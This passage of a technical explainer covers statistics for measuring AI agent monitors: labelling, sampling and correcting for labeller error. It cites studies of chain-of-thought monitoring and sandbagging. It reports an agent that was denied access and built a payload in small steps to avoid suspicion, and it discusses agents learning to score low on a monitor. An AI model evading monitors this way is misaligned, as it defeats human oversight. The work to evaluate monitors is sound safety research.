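This method uses no labels, but it relies instead on the assumption that the monitors err independently, and three monitors leave no spare equations to test that assumption. Three copies of one monitor would agree on every case, and the method would estimate that all three were perfect. Monitors built on similar language models could come close to this, since they may all wrongly flag the same unusual but harmless action.

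An operator can also avoid labelling by planting harmful actions in the traffic, since their labels are known in advance. The share of planted actions that the monitor flags is its TPR on actions of that kind. Planting doesn't measure precision, because it doesn't show which flags on ordinary traffic are correct. Counting planted actions as correct flags would inflate the precision. If the operator planted 100 harmful actions in the running example and the monitor caught 80, precision would appear to rise from 7.4% to 160 / 1,159, or 13.8%. Planting is more useful when combined with labelled flags, because the two together give an estimate of the total number of harmful actions. If reviewers find 80 real harmful actions among the flags, and the TPR on planted actions is 80%, the traffic probably contained about 100 real ones, provided the planted actions are as hard to detect as the real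 ones.

An outside count of errors gives only an upper limit on precision. If an audit established that 100 of the actions were harmful without identifying them, at most 100 of the 1,079 flags could be right, so precision would be between zero and 9.3%. The auditors would also have had to label cases to arrive at that count.

### Bounding the TPR when no single response can be labelled

For some kinds of misbehaviour, no authority could label an individual case. This problem is common in studies of chain-of-thought monitoring. A monitor can check a language model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its answer, for signs that something improper influenced the answer.

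Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, added to medical questions a sentence that named a wrong option and said, for example, that most of the model's colleagues believed it was correct. If the model chooses that option, the sentence may have swayed it, or it may have made the same mistake without the sentence, and one response isn't enough to tell which. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, had the same difficulty when they asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes and told them that the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold. An estimate of 36 million is neither biased nor unbiased by itself, so they compared many responses with the good cause on either side.

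Researchers can still measure how often the added sentence, or "intervention", changes the outcome. Let p₀ be the share of responses that give the suggested answer without the intervention, and p₁ the share with it. Of the suggested answers given with the intervention, at least a share

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

must be due to it. The monitor flags some share F of these suggested answers. What the researchers want is its TPR on the answers that the intervention caused. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, prove that this TPR lies between two limits:

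(F + R − 1) / R ≤ TPR ≤ F / R

(A lower limit below 0 counts as 0, and an upper limit above 1 counts as 1.)

Suppose a model gives the suggested answer in 20 of 100 responses without a hint and in 50 of 100 with one. Then R is 0.6, and the hint caused at least 30 of the 50 answers. The monitor flags 35 of the 50. If the hint caused exactly 30, the monitor could have flagged all 30, for a TPR of 100%, or it could have flagged the 20 answers that the model would have given anyway and only 15 of the 30, for a TPR of 50%. The hint may have caused more than 30 answers, because it could also have led the model away from the suggested answer in some responses, but the TPR would still be between 50% and 100%.

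Collecting more responses would not bring the limits together, because the gap between them doesn't come from sample size. The limits meet if the monitor flags all of the suggested answers or none of them. Otherwise, they meet only if the model never gives the suggested answer without the hint. Researchers can get close to this last condition by suggesting answers that the model would hardly ever give without the hint.

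The usual published figure is the upper limit. Fu and colleagues trained three models in three ways to describe such influences more openly, and tested each with three monitors. They multiplied each limit by the share of intervention responses *without* the target outcome that the monitor correctly did not flag. The score based on the upper limit rose in all 27 combinations and the one based on the lower limit rose in 26, so the overall improvement doesn't depend on which limit is used. The choice can matter for individual tasks, however. In one test with hinted answers to logic problems, training raised the upper score by 12.45 points but reduced the lower one by 6.22.

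The upper limit is almost useless when the intervention is weak. If a hint raises the share of suggested answers from 49% to 50%, R is only 0.02, and a monitor that flags 2% of those answers has an upper limit of 100% and a lower limit of zero.

Chance can also make an intervention appear to have an effect when it has none. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) originally kept every question on which the intervention appeared to have a positive effect, as they explain in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, a post on OpenAI's research blog. With 30 responses for each version of a question, about half the questions with no real effect pass that test by chance. Requiring a large effect creates another problem, because the questions that pass are disproportionately those where chance exaggerated the effect. They therefore use 60% of the responses to decide whether a question qualifies and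 the other 40% to calculate its score.

The change affected one of their own findings, that the monitor seemed to get worse at detecting sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) during the training of a frontier model. Under the new rule, too few questions qualified late in training to report a score. The model had mostly stopped sandbagging on those questions, and the apparent decline was noise.

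### Who can supply the labels

Where individual cases can be labelled, operators have a choice of authorities, and each can label different cases.

| Authority | Cases it can label | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expert reviewers | any case they have time for | may lack context, such as what the user was allowed to do |
| Executable tests | any case that the test covers | detect only what the test checks |
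| Later outcomes | flagged and passed cases alike | arrive late, and some harm never comes to light |
| Planted cases | only the planted ones | may be easier to detect than real errors |
| The user | what the user saw and understood | may overlook the error, or be the culprit |

Later outcomes worked well as labels for Finley's tornado forecasts because the forecasts didn't affect whether a tornado came. They work less well for a monitor that blocks what it flags, because a blocked action has no outcome to show whether the flag was right. An operator who wants outcome labels for flagged actions has to let some of them run, preferably in a copy of the system where they can do no damage.

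Executable tests are fast and consistent, and they can label unflagged cases as easily as flagged ones. For example, if a coding task is impossible to complete honestly, a model whose program passes the tests must have cheated. This label is reliable only if the task really is impossible, and a capable model may find a legitimate solution that the designers overlooked.

Sometimes one study needs labels from two authorities, and its figures then shouldn't be read as if they came from one. In *ABSENTIA*, Duarte, Oke and colleagues (2026) describe a system of language-model agents that searches the source code of web applications for places where users can reach data they have no right to see. They measured its TPR on 30 published flaws that a human auditor had verified, and it found 19 (63%). For 17 of the 30, it also correctly stopped reporting the flaw once the developers had fixed it, which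 is better evidence that it had found the flaw itself and wasn't just flagging that part of the code.

Duarte and colleagues couldn't use the list of known flaws to measure precision, because a finding that isn't on the list may be a real flaw that nobody has published. They instead had a language model check the system's findings, and it confirmed 51%. So the TPR relies on human verification, while the precision relies on a model's judgement. An auditor who examined the same findings might have confirmed more or fewer of them.

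### A review of 610 flagged sessions

A review by Snowflake, a cloud data company, shows how much a label can depend on information outside the flagged text. Its detector reads the whole sequence of an agent's requests, actions and results, and looks mainly for people using agents for cyber misuse. Reviewers examined 610 sessions that the detector had flagged in the company's own internal data:

| Reviewers' verdict | Sessions | Share |
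|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised work | 561 | 92.0% |

Precision is 3.4% counting only the confirmed sessions, and would be 8.0% (49 / 610) if all the candidate and unresolved sessions turned out to be real. Reporting only one figure would hide how much precision depends on these 28 undecided sessions, which outnumber the confirmed ones.

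Most of the false positives were legitimate work that resembled an attack, such as defensive security reviews, permission checks and troubleshooting. The reviewers looked at the original requests, the evidence of authorisation, the agent's actions and the outcomes. Two sessions with the same commands could deserve opposite labels because only one user had permission. Snowflake found that the model's confidence was a poor substitute for this context, which is a reason to be wary of estimating precision from average scores in this setting.

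The number of confirmed sessions also depends on what counts as a positive. They include attempts that other safeguards blocked and cases where the agent went beyond what the user asked for. A reviewer who counted only completed misuse by a person would have confirmed fewer.

Snowflake does not present these results as the detector's accuracy in production, noting that the detector selected the sessions and that the reviewers applied a conservative standard. The review covered only flagged sessions, so it can't give a TPR. It also can't give an FPR without the total number of sessions the detector examined. With that total, the 561 authorised sessions would be enough for a good estimate of the FPR.

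### Employee reports and OpenAI's internal monitor

OpenAI monitors the coding agents its own staff use. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the monitor is built on GPT-5.4 Thinking and reviews each conversation within 30 minutes of its end, including the agent's reasoning and tool use. Over five months it covered tens of millions of agent runs. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, and no real conversation triggered an alert at the highest severity.

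OpenAI reported that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as others. If the employees' reports are used as the labels, the monitor's TPR on those cases is 100%. Its TPR on all cases may be different, because the reported cases are probably not a representative sample. Employees report what they notice, and conduct that is obvious to a person is probably obvious to the monitor too. In one incident that OpenAI described, an agent that had been denied access built a payload in small steps so that no single step looked suspicious. An employee who checked only the finished work could easily have missed this.

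Suppose the agents misbehaved 1,000 times and employees reported the 40 most blatant cases. A monitor that flagged those 40 and 260 of the other 960 would catch every case employees reported, but its TPR would be only 30%. The extra cases that OpenAI's monitor found show that employees overlook some misconduct, but they put no upper limit on how much both the employees and the monitor missed.

OpenAI acknowledged that it cannot yet confidently measure the miss rate on open-ended real traffic. It said that doing so would take more targeted evaluations and more red-teaming, in which people deliberately provoke or imitate misconduct. The latest monitor had a perfect score on one such evaluation, in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI noted that the exercise is in several ways easier for the monitor than real use.

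The 1,000 or so alerts don't give a precision either. Many came from cases OpenAI planted in its own red-teaming, which would inflate the figure. To find the precision on ordinary work, OpenAI would have to exclude those cases and calculate the share of the remaining alerts that its investigators confirmed.

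## How to sample and label cases with a limited budget

To measure a monitor's miss rate, a team has to label some of the cases that the monitor passed. In the running example there are 98,921 of these, and the team might have time to label about 2,000. The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Fix the population: one version of the monitor, one threshold and one period. Count the flagged and the passed actions.
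2. Draw flagged actions at random.
3. Draw passed actions with known probabilities, none of them zero.
4. Hide the monitor's verdict and score from the labellers.
5. Weight each label by the inverse of its sampling probability, so that an action drawn with a probability of 1 in 50 counts as 50 actions.
6. Report an interval with every rate.

### The population and the hidden verdict

A measured rate applies only to cases that could have entered the sample. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) used a language model to pick out security rules from CLAUDE.md files, which contain developers' plain-language instructions for the coding agent Claude Code. A simple program first selected lines and sentences containing words such as "never" or "must", and the model judged only those. It recognised about 67% of the security rules among them. But a security practitioner read 50 of the files in full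 and found 95 security rules, of which the program had selected only 63. The two steps together therefore find about 45% of the security rules in the files. The same problem arises if some of an agent's actions never reach its monitor, for example because they run inside a script that the agent wrote.

Labellers who know which actions the monitor flagged will probably look harder for problems in those and may skim the rest. Both habits make the monitor look better. The simplest precaution is to mix flagged and passed actions in one queue, in random order, with the scores removed. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026) describes a similar precaution in an audit of face recognition data, which looked for people who appear in both the training and the test photographs. The reviewers judged only flagged pairs of photographs, so they knew the verdict, but they did not see the similarity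 score that had caused the flag.

Researchers don't always take this precaution. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, tested "scanners", language models that read records of agents' test runs and flag signs that the test itself is faulty. The people who labelled the final test set could see the scanners' output. This probably biased some labels towards the scanners' verdicts, but it's impossible to tell from the paper how many.

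### Labelling the flagged actions

Suppose the team labels 200 of the 1,079 flagged actions, drawn at random, and finds 15 harmful. The estimated precision is 15 / 200, or 7.5%, and the estimated number of harmful actions among all the flags is about 81. (The true figures are 7.4% and 80.)

Another random sample would have given a slightly different result, so the estimate needs an interval. The textbook formula takes the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which here gives 3.8% to 11.2%. The formula works badly for small samples and for shares near 0 or 1. If none of the 200 flags were harmful, it would give an interval of zero width, as if the team had proved that every flag was wrong. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against it for this reason and recommends Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is

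(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share found in the sample, n is the number of labels, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.075 and n = 200, the interval for precision runs from 4.6% to 12.0%. It extends further above the estimate than below it because 7.5% is closer to 0% than to 100%.

The choice of interval formula matters more when there are few positives. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example with recall of 0.88 measured on 30 positives. The textbook interval is 0.763 to 0.996 and the Wilson interval is 0.719 to 0.955, so the textbook formula makes near-perfect recall look possible. In simulations for *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), the Wilson interval and the Bayesian Jeffreys interval gave the best combination of width and reliability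 for yes-or-no data.

These intervals assume that the labelled cases are independent. Twenty flags from one session may all have the same cause, in which case they provide little more information than one flag. Yan had the same problem with rules from the same code repository, and dealt with it by resampling whole repositories thousands of times and recalculating the rates each time. A team measuring an agent's monitor could resample whole sessions in the same way.

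### Labelling the passed actions

The team also labels a random sample of 2,000 of the 98,921 passed actions and finds none harmful. The estimated TPR is then 100%, which is too high because the monitor misses 20 harmful actions.

A sample with no harmful actions still sets an upper limit on the misses. If a share r of the passed actions were harmful, the probability of finding none in n labels would be (1 − r)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when r is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. If 2,000 labels turn up no harmful actions, the upper limit is 3 / 2,000, or 0.15%. That is about 148 misses among the 98,921 passed actions, compared with the 81 harmful actions among the flags. The TPR could be as low as 81 / (81 + 148), or 35%.

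The 35% lower limit on the TPR treats the estimate of 81 harmful flags as exact. At the low end of the interval for precision, there would be only about 50 harmful flags, and the TPR could be as low as 25%. Labelling all 1,079 flags would remove this second source of doubt, but it would only bring the limit back to 35%. After that, the remaining labels are better used on passed actions.

To guarantee a TPR of 70%, the team would need to label about 8,550 passed actions and find no misses among them. With 20 misses in the population, a sample of that size has only about a 16% chance of containing none. If it contained one, the guarantee would drop to about 60%.

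With 2,000 labels, on the other hand, a clean sample is the most likely result:

| Misses found in 2,000 labels | Probability | Estimated misses in total | Estimated TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 27% | 49 | 62% |
| 2 | 5% | 99 | 45% |

None of these estimates is close to the true TPR of 80%. Each miss found in the sample counts as 49 misses, so the estimate moves in large jumps.

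Lawyers faced this problem when they began using classifiers to find relevant documents among millions. They call the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant "elusion". According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), a sample of 2,399 documents is enough to estimate elusion to within 2 percentage points, which led to "an odd fixation on the number 2399" in the field. That margin is far too wide for the agent's monitor, because 2% of the passed actions is nearly 2,000, and only 100 of all the actions are harmful.

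It would be even less efficient to ignore the flags and draw labels at random from all the traffic. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, show that the number of labels needed is then proportional to

TPR × (1 − TPR) / (w² × base rate)

where w is the desired precision of the estimate. For a TPR of 80%, a standard error of 5 percentage points and a base rate of 0.1%, this comes to about 64,000 labels. The base rate is in the denominator because only positives say anything about the TPR, and random sampling finds about one for every thousand labels. Accuracy has no such penalty, since every label counts towards it.

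Sampling flagged and passed cases separately also requires a different interval for the TPR. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) examines this design for document searches. One method it considers treats recall as a simple share of the relevant documents found, which assumes that both groups were sampled at the same rate. Here the team labelled about one in 5 flagged actions and one in 49 passed actions, so applying the Wilson formula directly to the TPR would give a misleading interval.

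### Stratified sampling

An action that scored just below the monitor's threshold is more likely to be a miss than one that scored near zero, so it makes sense to sample actions near the threshold more heavily. In stratified sampling, the team divides the cases into groups (strata), draws a random sample from each, and weights each group's results by the group's size.

Suppose the team labels half of the 1,000 highest-scoring passed actions and finds 8 harmful. It uses its other 1,500 labels on the remaining 97,921 passed actions and finds none harmful.

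| Group | Actions | Labelled | Weight of each label | Harmful labels | Estimated harmful actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,079 | 200 | 5.4 | 15 | 81 |
| Passed, 1,000 highest scores | 1,000 | 500 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| Passed, all others | 97,921 | 1,500 | 65.3 | 0 | 0 |

The estimated TPR is 81 / (81 + 16), or 84%, which is close to the true value. Without the weights, the estimate would be 15 / 23, or 65%, because the team labelled a much larger share of the high-scoring misses than of the flags.

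The split sample also gives steadier estimates. If 16 of the 20 misses are among the 1,000 highest-scoring passed actions, the estimated number of misses has a standard deviation of about 31 with 2,000 random labels and about 17 with the split sample.

However, it doesn't improve the worst case. Even with 1,500 clean labels, there could still be 3 / 1,500 × 97,921, or about 196, misses among the low-scoring actions. The TPR could therefore be as low as 81 / (81 + 16 + 196), or 28%, which is worse than the 35% from the simple random sample. If one of the 1,500 labeled actions had been harmful, it would have counted as 65 misses and reduced the TPR estimate from 84% to 50%.

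To close this gap without many more labels, the team has to assume that almost all of the monitor's misses have high scores. A guaranteed TPR of 70% requires harmful actions to be rarer than about 1 in 5,200 among the low-scoring ones, and showing this by random labelling would take about 15,700 clean labels. In the high-scoring group, 1.6% of actions are harmful, and even a small fraction of that rate among the rest would mean hundreds of misses, so it isn't enough to assume that harmful actions become less common as the score falls.

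The assumption is reasonable for mistakes that the monitor scores as somewhat suspicious. It is least reasonable for an agent that has learned what the monitor flags, since its harmful actions could score as low as ordinary ones. Planted harmful actions can partly test the assumption. If nearly all the planted actions that go unflagged still have high scores, the assumption is more believable, at least for similar harmful actions.

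Simulations of stratified sampling may not show how much the results depend on this assumption. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) describes a classifier that finds paragraphs about topics such as wages in records of a central bank's talks with firms. In a simulation with 1,000 repetitions, drawing 60 paragraphs from each of ten score bands instead of sampling at random reduced the spread of the recall estimates from 0.034 to 0.014. But the simulation relied on spot checks, which suggested that low-scoring paragraphs were very rarely about wages. If the spot checks had missed a group of low-scoring paragraphs about wages, the real estimates would vary more than the simulated ones.

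Stratified sampling also helps with flagged cases. *Contamination at the Operating Point* divided its flags into six bands by similarity score and sampled 10 people from each. It added 20 more from each of the two bands nearest the threshold, where the auditors expected the lowest precision. Overall precision was the average of the band precisions, weighted by the number of flags in each band. Reviewers left out cases where the training photograph showed no usable face, so the result assumes those flags were right about as often as the others in their band.

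### Score-weighted sampling

A team can use importance sampling, giving each case its own probability of selection that rises with its score, instead of grouping cases into a few bands. The estimated number of misses is the sum of 1 / probability over the harmful cases in the sample. This estimate is right on average even if the scores are poor, as long as no case has a probability of zero, but poor scores make it vary widely from sample to sample. For example, if a low-scoring action had a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection and turned out to be harmful, it would count as 1,000 misses.

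Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combine the two methods by dividing the cases into strata and then sampling by score within each stratum. They tested this on six datasets by estimating the share of a classifier's predictions that were wrong, which is the base rate for a monitor that detects that classifier's errors.

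The largest dataset had 342,035 cases, and its classifier was wrong about 0.44% of them, so a random sample of 500 would contain about two errors on average. With 500 labels, the combined method cut the mean squared error by a factor of 6.3 compared with random sampling, which would need over 3,000 labels to do as well. The estimated error rate was typically off by about 0.12 percentage points, rather than 0.30. Stratifying alone cut the mean squared error by a factor of 2.6, and sampling by score alone cut it by a factor of 4.2.

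The gains were smaller elsewhere. On a breast cancer dataset with 50 labels, sampling by score alone had an efficiency of 0.92, slightly worse than random sampling, because the scores predicted the errors poorly. Adding strata raised the efficiency to 1.65. With 2,500 labels on the largest dataset, sampling by score alone did about as well as the combined method.

A team that labels in batches can use the results of each batch to decide which cases to sample next. Marchant and Rubinstein's method uses the labels so far to estimate how likely each remaining case is to be positive, then adjusts the sampling probabilities accordingly. It matched or beat the alternatives in six of their seven tests. When Marsigli and Lopez de Haro tried adaptive importance sampling on images of handwritten digits, 100 labels were equivalent to about 1,030 randomly sampled ones, compared with about 900 for their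 own method.

These large gains come from tasks where errors are rare and the scores are informative. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) reports a mean squared error up to 28% below that of random sampling with 70 labels. Random sampling would need about 97 labels to match that. The method divides test questions into strata and gives more labels to strata where the results vary more. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) works with rare categories and budgets under 300 labels. It notes that efficient sampling depends on accurate estimates of how likely each case is to be positive, so its algorithm recalibrates the scores as the labels come in.

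The same weighting works when a model supplies the labels, as in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), but the model's labeling errors carry over into the estimates.

### Verification bias

Many organisations label only the cases they had a reason to investigate. If they investigate only flagged cases, the monitor will have caught every harmful action they know about. In the running example, they would find 80 harmful actions, all flagged, and the apparent TPR would be 100%.

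Medical researchers call this verification bias. Doctors usually send patients for a biopsy only after an abnormal scan, so they know little about the disease in patients whose scans were normal. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example with 500 patients:

| Scan | Patients | Biopsied | Diseased among those biopsied |
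|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among the biopsied patients, the scan found 50 of 55 cases of disease, a true positive rate of 91%. But three quarters of the patients with abnormal scans had a biopsy, compared with a tenth of those with normal scans.

Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction in 1983. It applies the share of disease found among the biopsied patients in each group to the whole group:

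TPR = F a / (F a + U b)

F and U are the numbers of flagged and passed cases, and a and b are the shares of positives among the labelled cases in each group. In the example, 50 of the 75 labelled patients with abnormal scans have the disease, so the estimate for all 100 is about 67. Of the 40 labelled patients with normal scans, 5 have the disease, so the estimate for all 400 is 50. The corrected TPR is 67 / 117, or 57%, and the FPR falls from 42% to 9%. This correction is equivalent to weighting each label by the inverse of its sampling probability, with the probabilities calculated after sampling.

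The correction works if the choice of cases to verify depended only on the test's result. A random sample from each group meets this condition by design, but labels from ordinary investigations often don't. Suppose staff investigated five passed actions because users had complained about them, and all five were harmful. The corrected estimate would then be that all 98,921 passed actions were harmful.

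Precision can be biased in the same way. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* points out that predictive values are unbiased if verification depends only on the test result, but not if it also depends on other information about the patient. If reviewers open the most alarming flags first and run out of time, the precision among the flags they opened will be higher than the precision among all flags. Statisticians can sometimes adjust for the other reasons for verification if those reasons were recorded. For example, *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends the Begg and Greenes method to three screening tests, any of which could lead to verification. A company that runs several monitors on the same traffic would need a similar correction.

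Even when the condition holds, the corrected TPR is unstable if the sample contains few misses. Cronin and Vickers kept the number of biopsies of patients with normal scans at 40 and varied how many found disease. The corrected TPR was 57% with five, 77% with two, 87% with one and 100% with none. They also found a published study of a test for human papillomavirus that reported a corrected TPR of 100%. No disease was found in the patients who tested negative and had the follow-up examination, and a single case among them would have reduced the figure to 70%. The TPR in a large study of heart scans was much more stable because the study had found 32 misses. It was 65%, and would have been 68% with 25 misses or 62% with 40.

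### What weighting did to two sets of results

Yan's study of CLAUDE.md files shows that weighting can have a large effect. A language model sorted 4,661 lines and sentences into three groups, and two security practitioners labelled 60 from each group without seeing the model's answers. They settled disagreements by consulting a written list of Claude Code's controls.

| Model's verdict | Lines and sentences | Labelled | Weight of each label |
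|---|---|---|---|
| Not a security rule | 3,791 | 60 | 63.18 |
| Security rule, no built-in control to enforce it | 726 | 60 | 12.10 |
| Security rule with a matching built-in control | 144 | 60 | 2.40 |

On whether an item was a security rule at all, weighted precision was 89.4% (95% interval 81.6% to 95.8%) and weighted recall was 67.2% (52.3% to 86.7%). The recall implies that the model missed six security rules among the 60 items in the first group. With weighting, those six represent about 379 missed rules; without it, recall would be around 95%. One more miss among the 60 would have lowered the weighted recall to 64%, and one fewer would have raised it to 71%.

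For the question of whether a rule had a matching control, the weighted precision was only 35.0% (21.9% to 48.8%), and recall was 100%. The model often counted a control as a match when it could block a command but couldn't check the condition attached to it, such as "only when cutting a release". Yan gives no interval for the recall, and resampling can't produce one because the sample contains no misses. By the rule of three, finding no misses in 60 labels from the first group is still consistent with a miss rate of up to 5%, or about 190 missed rules, compared with about 50 correctly identified. Recall could therefore be as low as about 21%, although nothing in the study suggests that it is that low.

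Mohl and colleagues sampled in a similar way, aiming for 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark. One scanner, built on GPT-5.4, looked for tests with unclear instructions about the answer format. It flagged 14 of the 20 violations that human graders confirmed (70%). Weighting reduced its TPR to 25%, with an interval from 13% to 51%, because the six violations it missed came from large groups of unflagged transcripts, of which the graders had read only a small part. For a scanner that looked for agents getting access to the answers, weighting reduced the TPR from 84% to 70%.

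### How many labels to plan for

Mohl and colleagues also worked out how many transcripts people would need to label to answer three different questions:

| Question | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| Is the violation rate below 5%? | 59 clean transcripts if the labeller never misses a violation, about 75 if the labeller catches 80%, and 119 if 50% |
| What is the violation rate? | about 200 transcripts, for a margin of 5 percentage points if the rate is under 10% |
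| What is the scanner's TPR? | about 100 confirmed violations |

The first row is the rule of three, with the limit divided by the share of violations that the labeller catches. It also assumes that someone double-checks every violation found to rule out false alarms. The last row's target is the hardest to meet. With 100 confirmed violations and a true TPR of 85%, the lower limit of the estimate would be about 78%. But if 10% of transcripts contain a violation, finding 100 violations by random sampling means reading about 1,000 transcripts. Mohl and colleagues fell short of this target even though they deliberately sampled flagged transcripts. Their graders confirmed 62 violations for one type of flaw and only 10 for another. For the type with 10, the interval for the GPT-5.4 scanner's TPR ran from 42% to 100%.

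These figures need adjusting for rarer errors. A margin of 5 percentage points is too wide to be useful for a base rate of 0.1%, and showing that the base rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases, all labelled negative, even with perfect labellers. The running example has only 100 harmful actions in the period, so collecting 100 confirmed positives would mean finding all of them.

The operator can instead combine several periods. Five periods in a row with the same split-sample results would give 7,500 clean labels on low-scoring actions. In the worst case, there would then be about 39 misses per period instead of 196, and the TPR would be about 59% instead of 28%. The combined result is an average over all the periods, so it is informative about the current monitor only if the monitor, the agent and the agent's work have stayed much the same.

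## What happens to the figures when the labels are wrong

Every estimate in the previous section treats the labels as correct. But labellers make mistakes, so the rates measure agreement with the labeller. If a reviewer marks a harmful flagged action as harmless, the correct flag counts as a false positive, and the opposite mistake makes a wrong flag count as a true positive.

*Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of software that looks for disease at the roots of teeth, suggests that developers can report "concordance" with experts, but shouldn't call it detection of the disease, if the labels come from experts who looked at the same X-ray as the software. Much the same applies to a monitor if the labels come from reviewers who read only the transcript that the monitor read.

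### The Rogan–Gladen correction

A team that knows how often its labeller errs can work back to the true share of harmful cases. The share that the labeller calls harmful depends on its TPR and FPR just as the share that a monitor flags does, so the equation that recovered the base rate from a monitor's log works here too. Written with the labeller's sensitivity (its TPR) and specificity (1 minus its FPR), it becomes

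true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here the observed share is the share that the labeller calls harmful. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests.

Suppose a labeller with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% reads 200 of the running monitor's flags and calls 24 of them (12%) harmful. The corrected precision is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 8.2%. About 9 of the 24 flags called harmful were probably harmless, and the labeller probably missed one or two harmful ones.

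*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that raw labels overstate a share when its true value is below (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity) and understate it when its true value is above that point. For this labeller the point is 33%, so labelling error makes a monitor with a true precision of 7.4% look better than it is, and would make one with a true precision of 90% appear to have 81.5%.

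The correction also adds uncertainty, because the team has to estimate the labeller's error rates from a sample. If it measures them on 50 harmful and 200 harmless flags, the interval that Lee and colleagues recommend to account for this uncertainty runs from about 2% to 15%. The Wilson interval for the uncorrected share is narrower, 8.2% to 17.2%, but it excludes the true precision of 7.4%.

A small validation sample can make the corrected figure nearly meaningless. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the correction to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Another study had put the test's sensitivity at 94.1% and its specificity at 96.9%. Correcting for these error rates reduces the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points.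 The specificity was estimated from only 32 uninfected people, one of whom had tested positive. The corrected figure would be 5.7% if none of them had tested positive and −1.0% if two had. A negative figure means that the error rates don't fit the survey data.

### Measuring the labeller on the right cases

Correcting measured precision for labelling errors requires the labeller's error rates on flagged cases. A monitor flags actions that look harmful, so the harmless actions among its flags are harder to label than average. Suppose the labeller's specificity is 99.5% on ordinary actions and 95% on flagged ones. A team that used the 99.5% figure would adjust the measured precision from 12% to 12.8%, which is further from the true value.

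Lee and colleagues favour the Rogan–Gladen correction because it still works when the share of positives differs between the validated cases and the rest. This holds only if the labeller's verdict depends solely on the truth about each case. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested that condition by having language models grade two other models' answers to exam questions. On biology questions, one grader's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.38 for the first model's answers but only 1.09 for the second's. The correction divides by that sum minus 1, so at 1.09 it magnifies any error in the inputs more than tenfold. When Fiedler used one model's error rates to correct both scores, one comparison favoured the wrong model with high confidence. In his simulations, a large enough gap between the two sets of error rates made the corrected comparison worse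 than the raw one.

A team comparing the precision of two monitors faces the same danger if it measures its labeller on only one monitor's flags.

### Rare violations and the labeller's false positives

Wrong labels distort the figures most when positives are rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues at Pinterest, 2026) explains this problem and describes a system that estimates each day what share of views went to content that breaks a policy.

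The system samples each item with a probability roughly proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score from another model. In three policy areas, this raised the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6 to 11 compared with sampling by views alone. In a simulation, using the fourth power of the score found even more violations but made the interval 2.9 times as wide, because a few items with very low probabilities dominated the result.

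A language model then labels the sample. If 0.1% of views go to violating content and the model has a false positive rate of 0.1%, about half of the violations it reports are false. With a sensitivity of 90%, the measured share is 0.19% instead of 0.1%. Poor sensitivity does much less harm. A labeller that missed half of all violations and made no false positives would report 0.05%, and its figure would still be half the true share if violations became rarer. The relative error from false positives, however, grows without limit as violations become rarer. Dobi and colleagues therefore tune the model's instructions mainly to reduce false positives, and treat a sudden rise in the measured share as suspect until someone has checked it.

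The same arithmetic applies to the passed actions in the running example, of which only 20 in 98,921 are harmful. A labeller with a sensitivity of 90% and an FPR of 0.1% would label 18 of those 20 as harmful, along with about 99 harmless actions. The monitor would then seem to have missed 117 harmful actions, and its TPR would appear to be 41% instead of 80%, even if every flagged action were labelled correctly. In a sample of 2,000 passed actions, wrongly labelling two harmless actions as harmful would have about the same effect, because each counts as about 49 misses. Someone should therefore check every apparent miss again before it goes into the estimate, which takes little work because there will be few of them.

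Dobi and colleagues normally don't apply the Rogan–Gladen correction, because estimating a very low false positive rate takes a great many validated negatives, and an imprecise estimate would add noise to the daily figure. As a rule of thumb, they apply it once the labeller's false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured share, or once its bias approaches the smallest change they need to detect. They draw the validation cases with the same sampling probabilities as the main sample, so that the error rates reflect the same mix of content.

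### Human approval as a label

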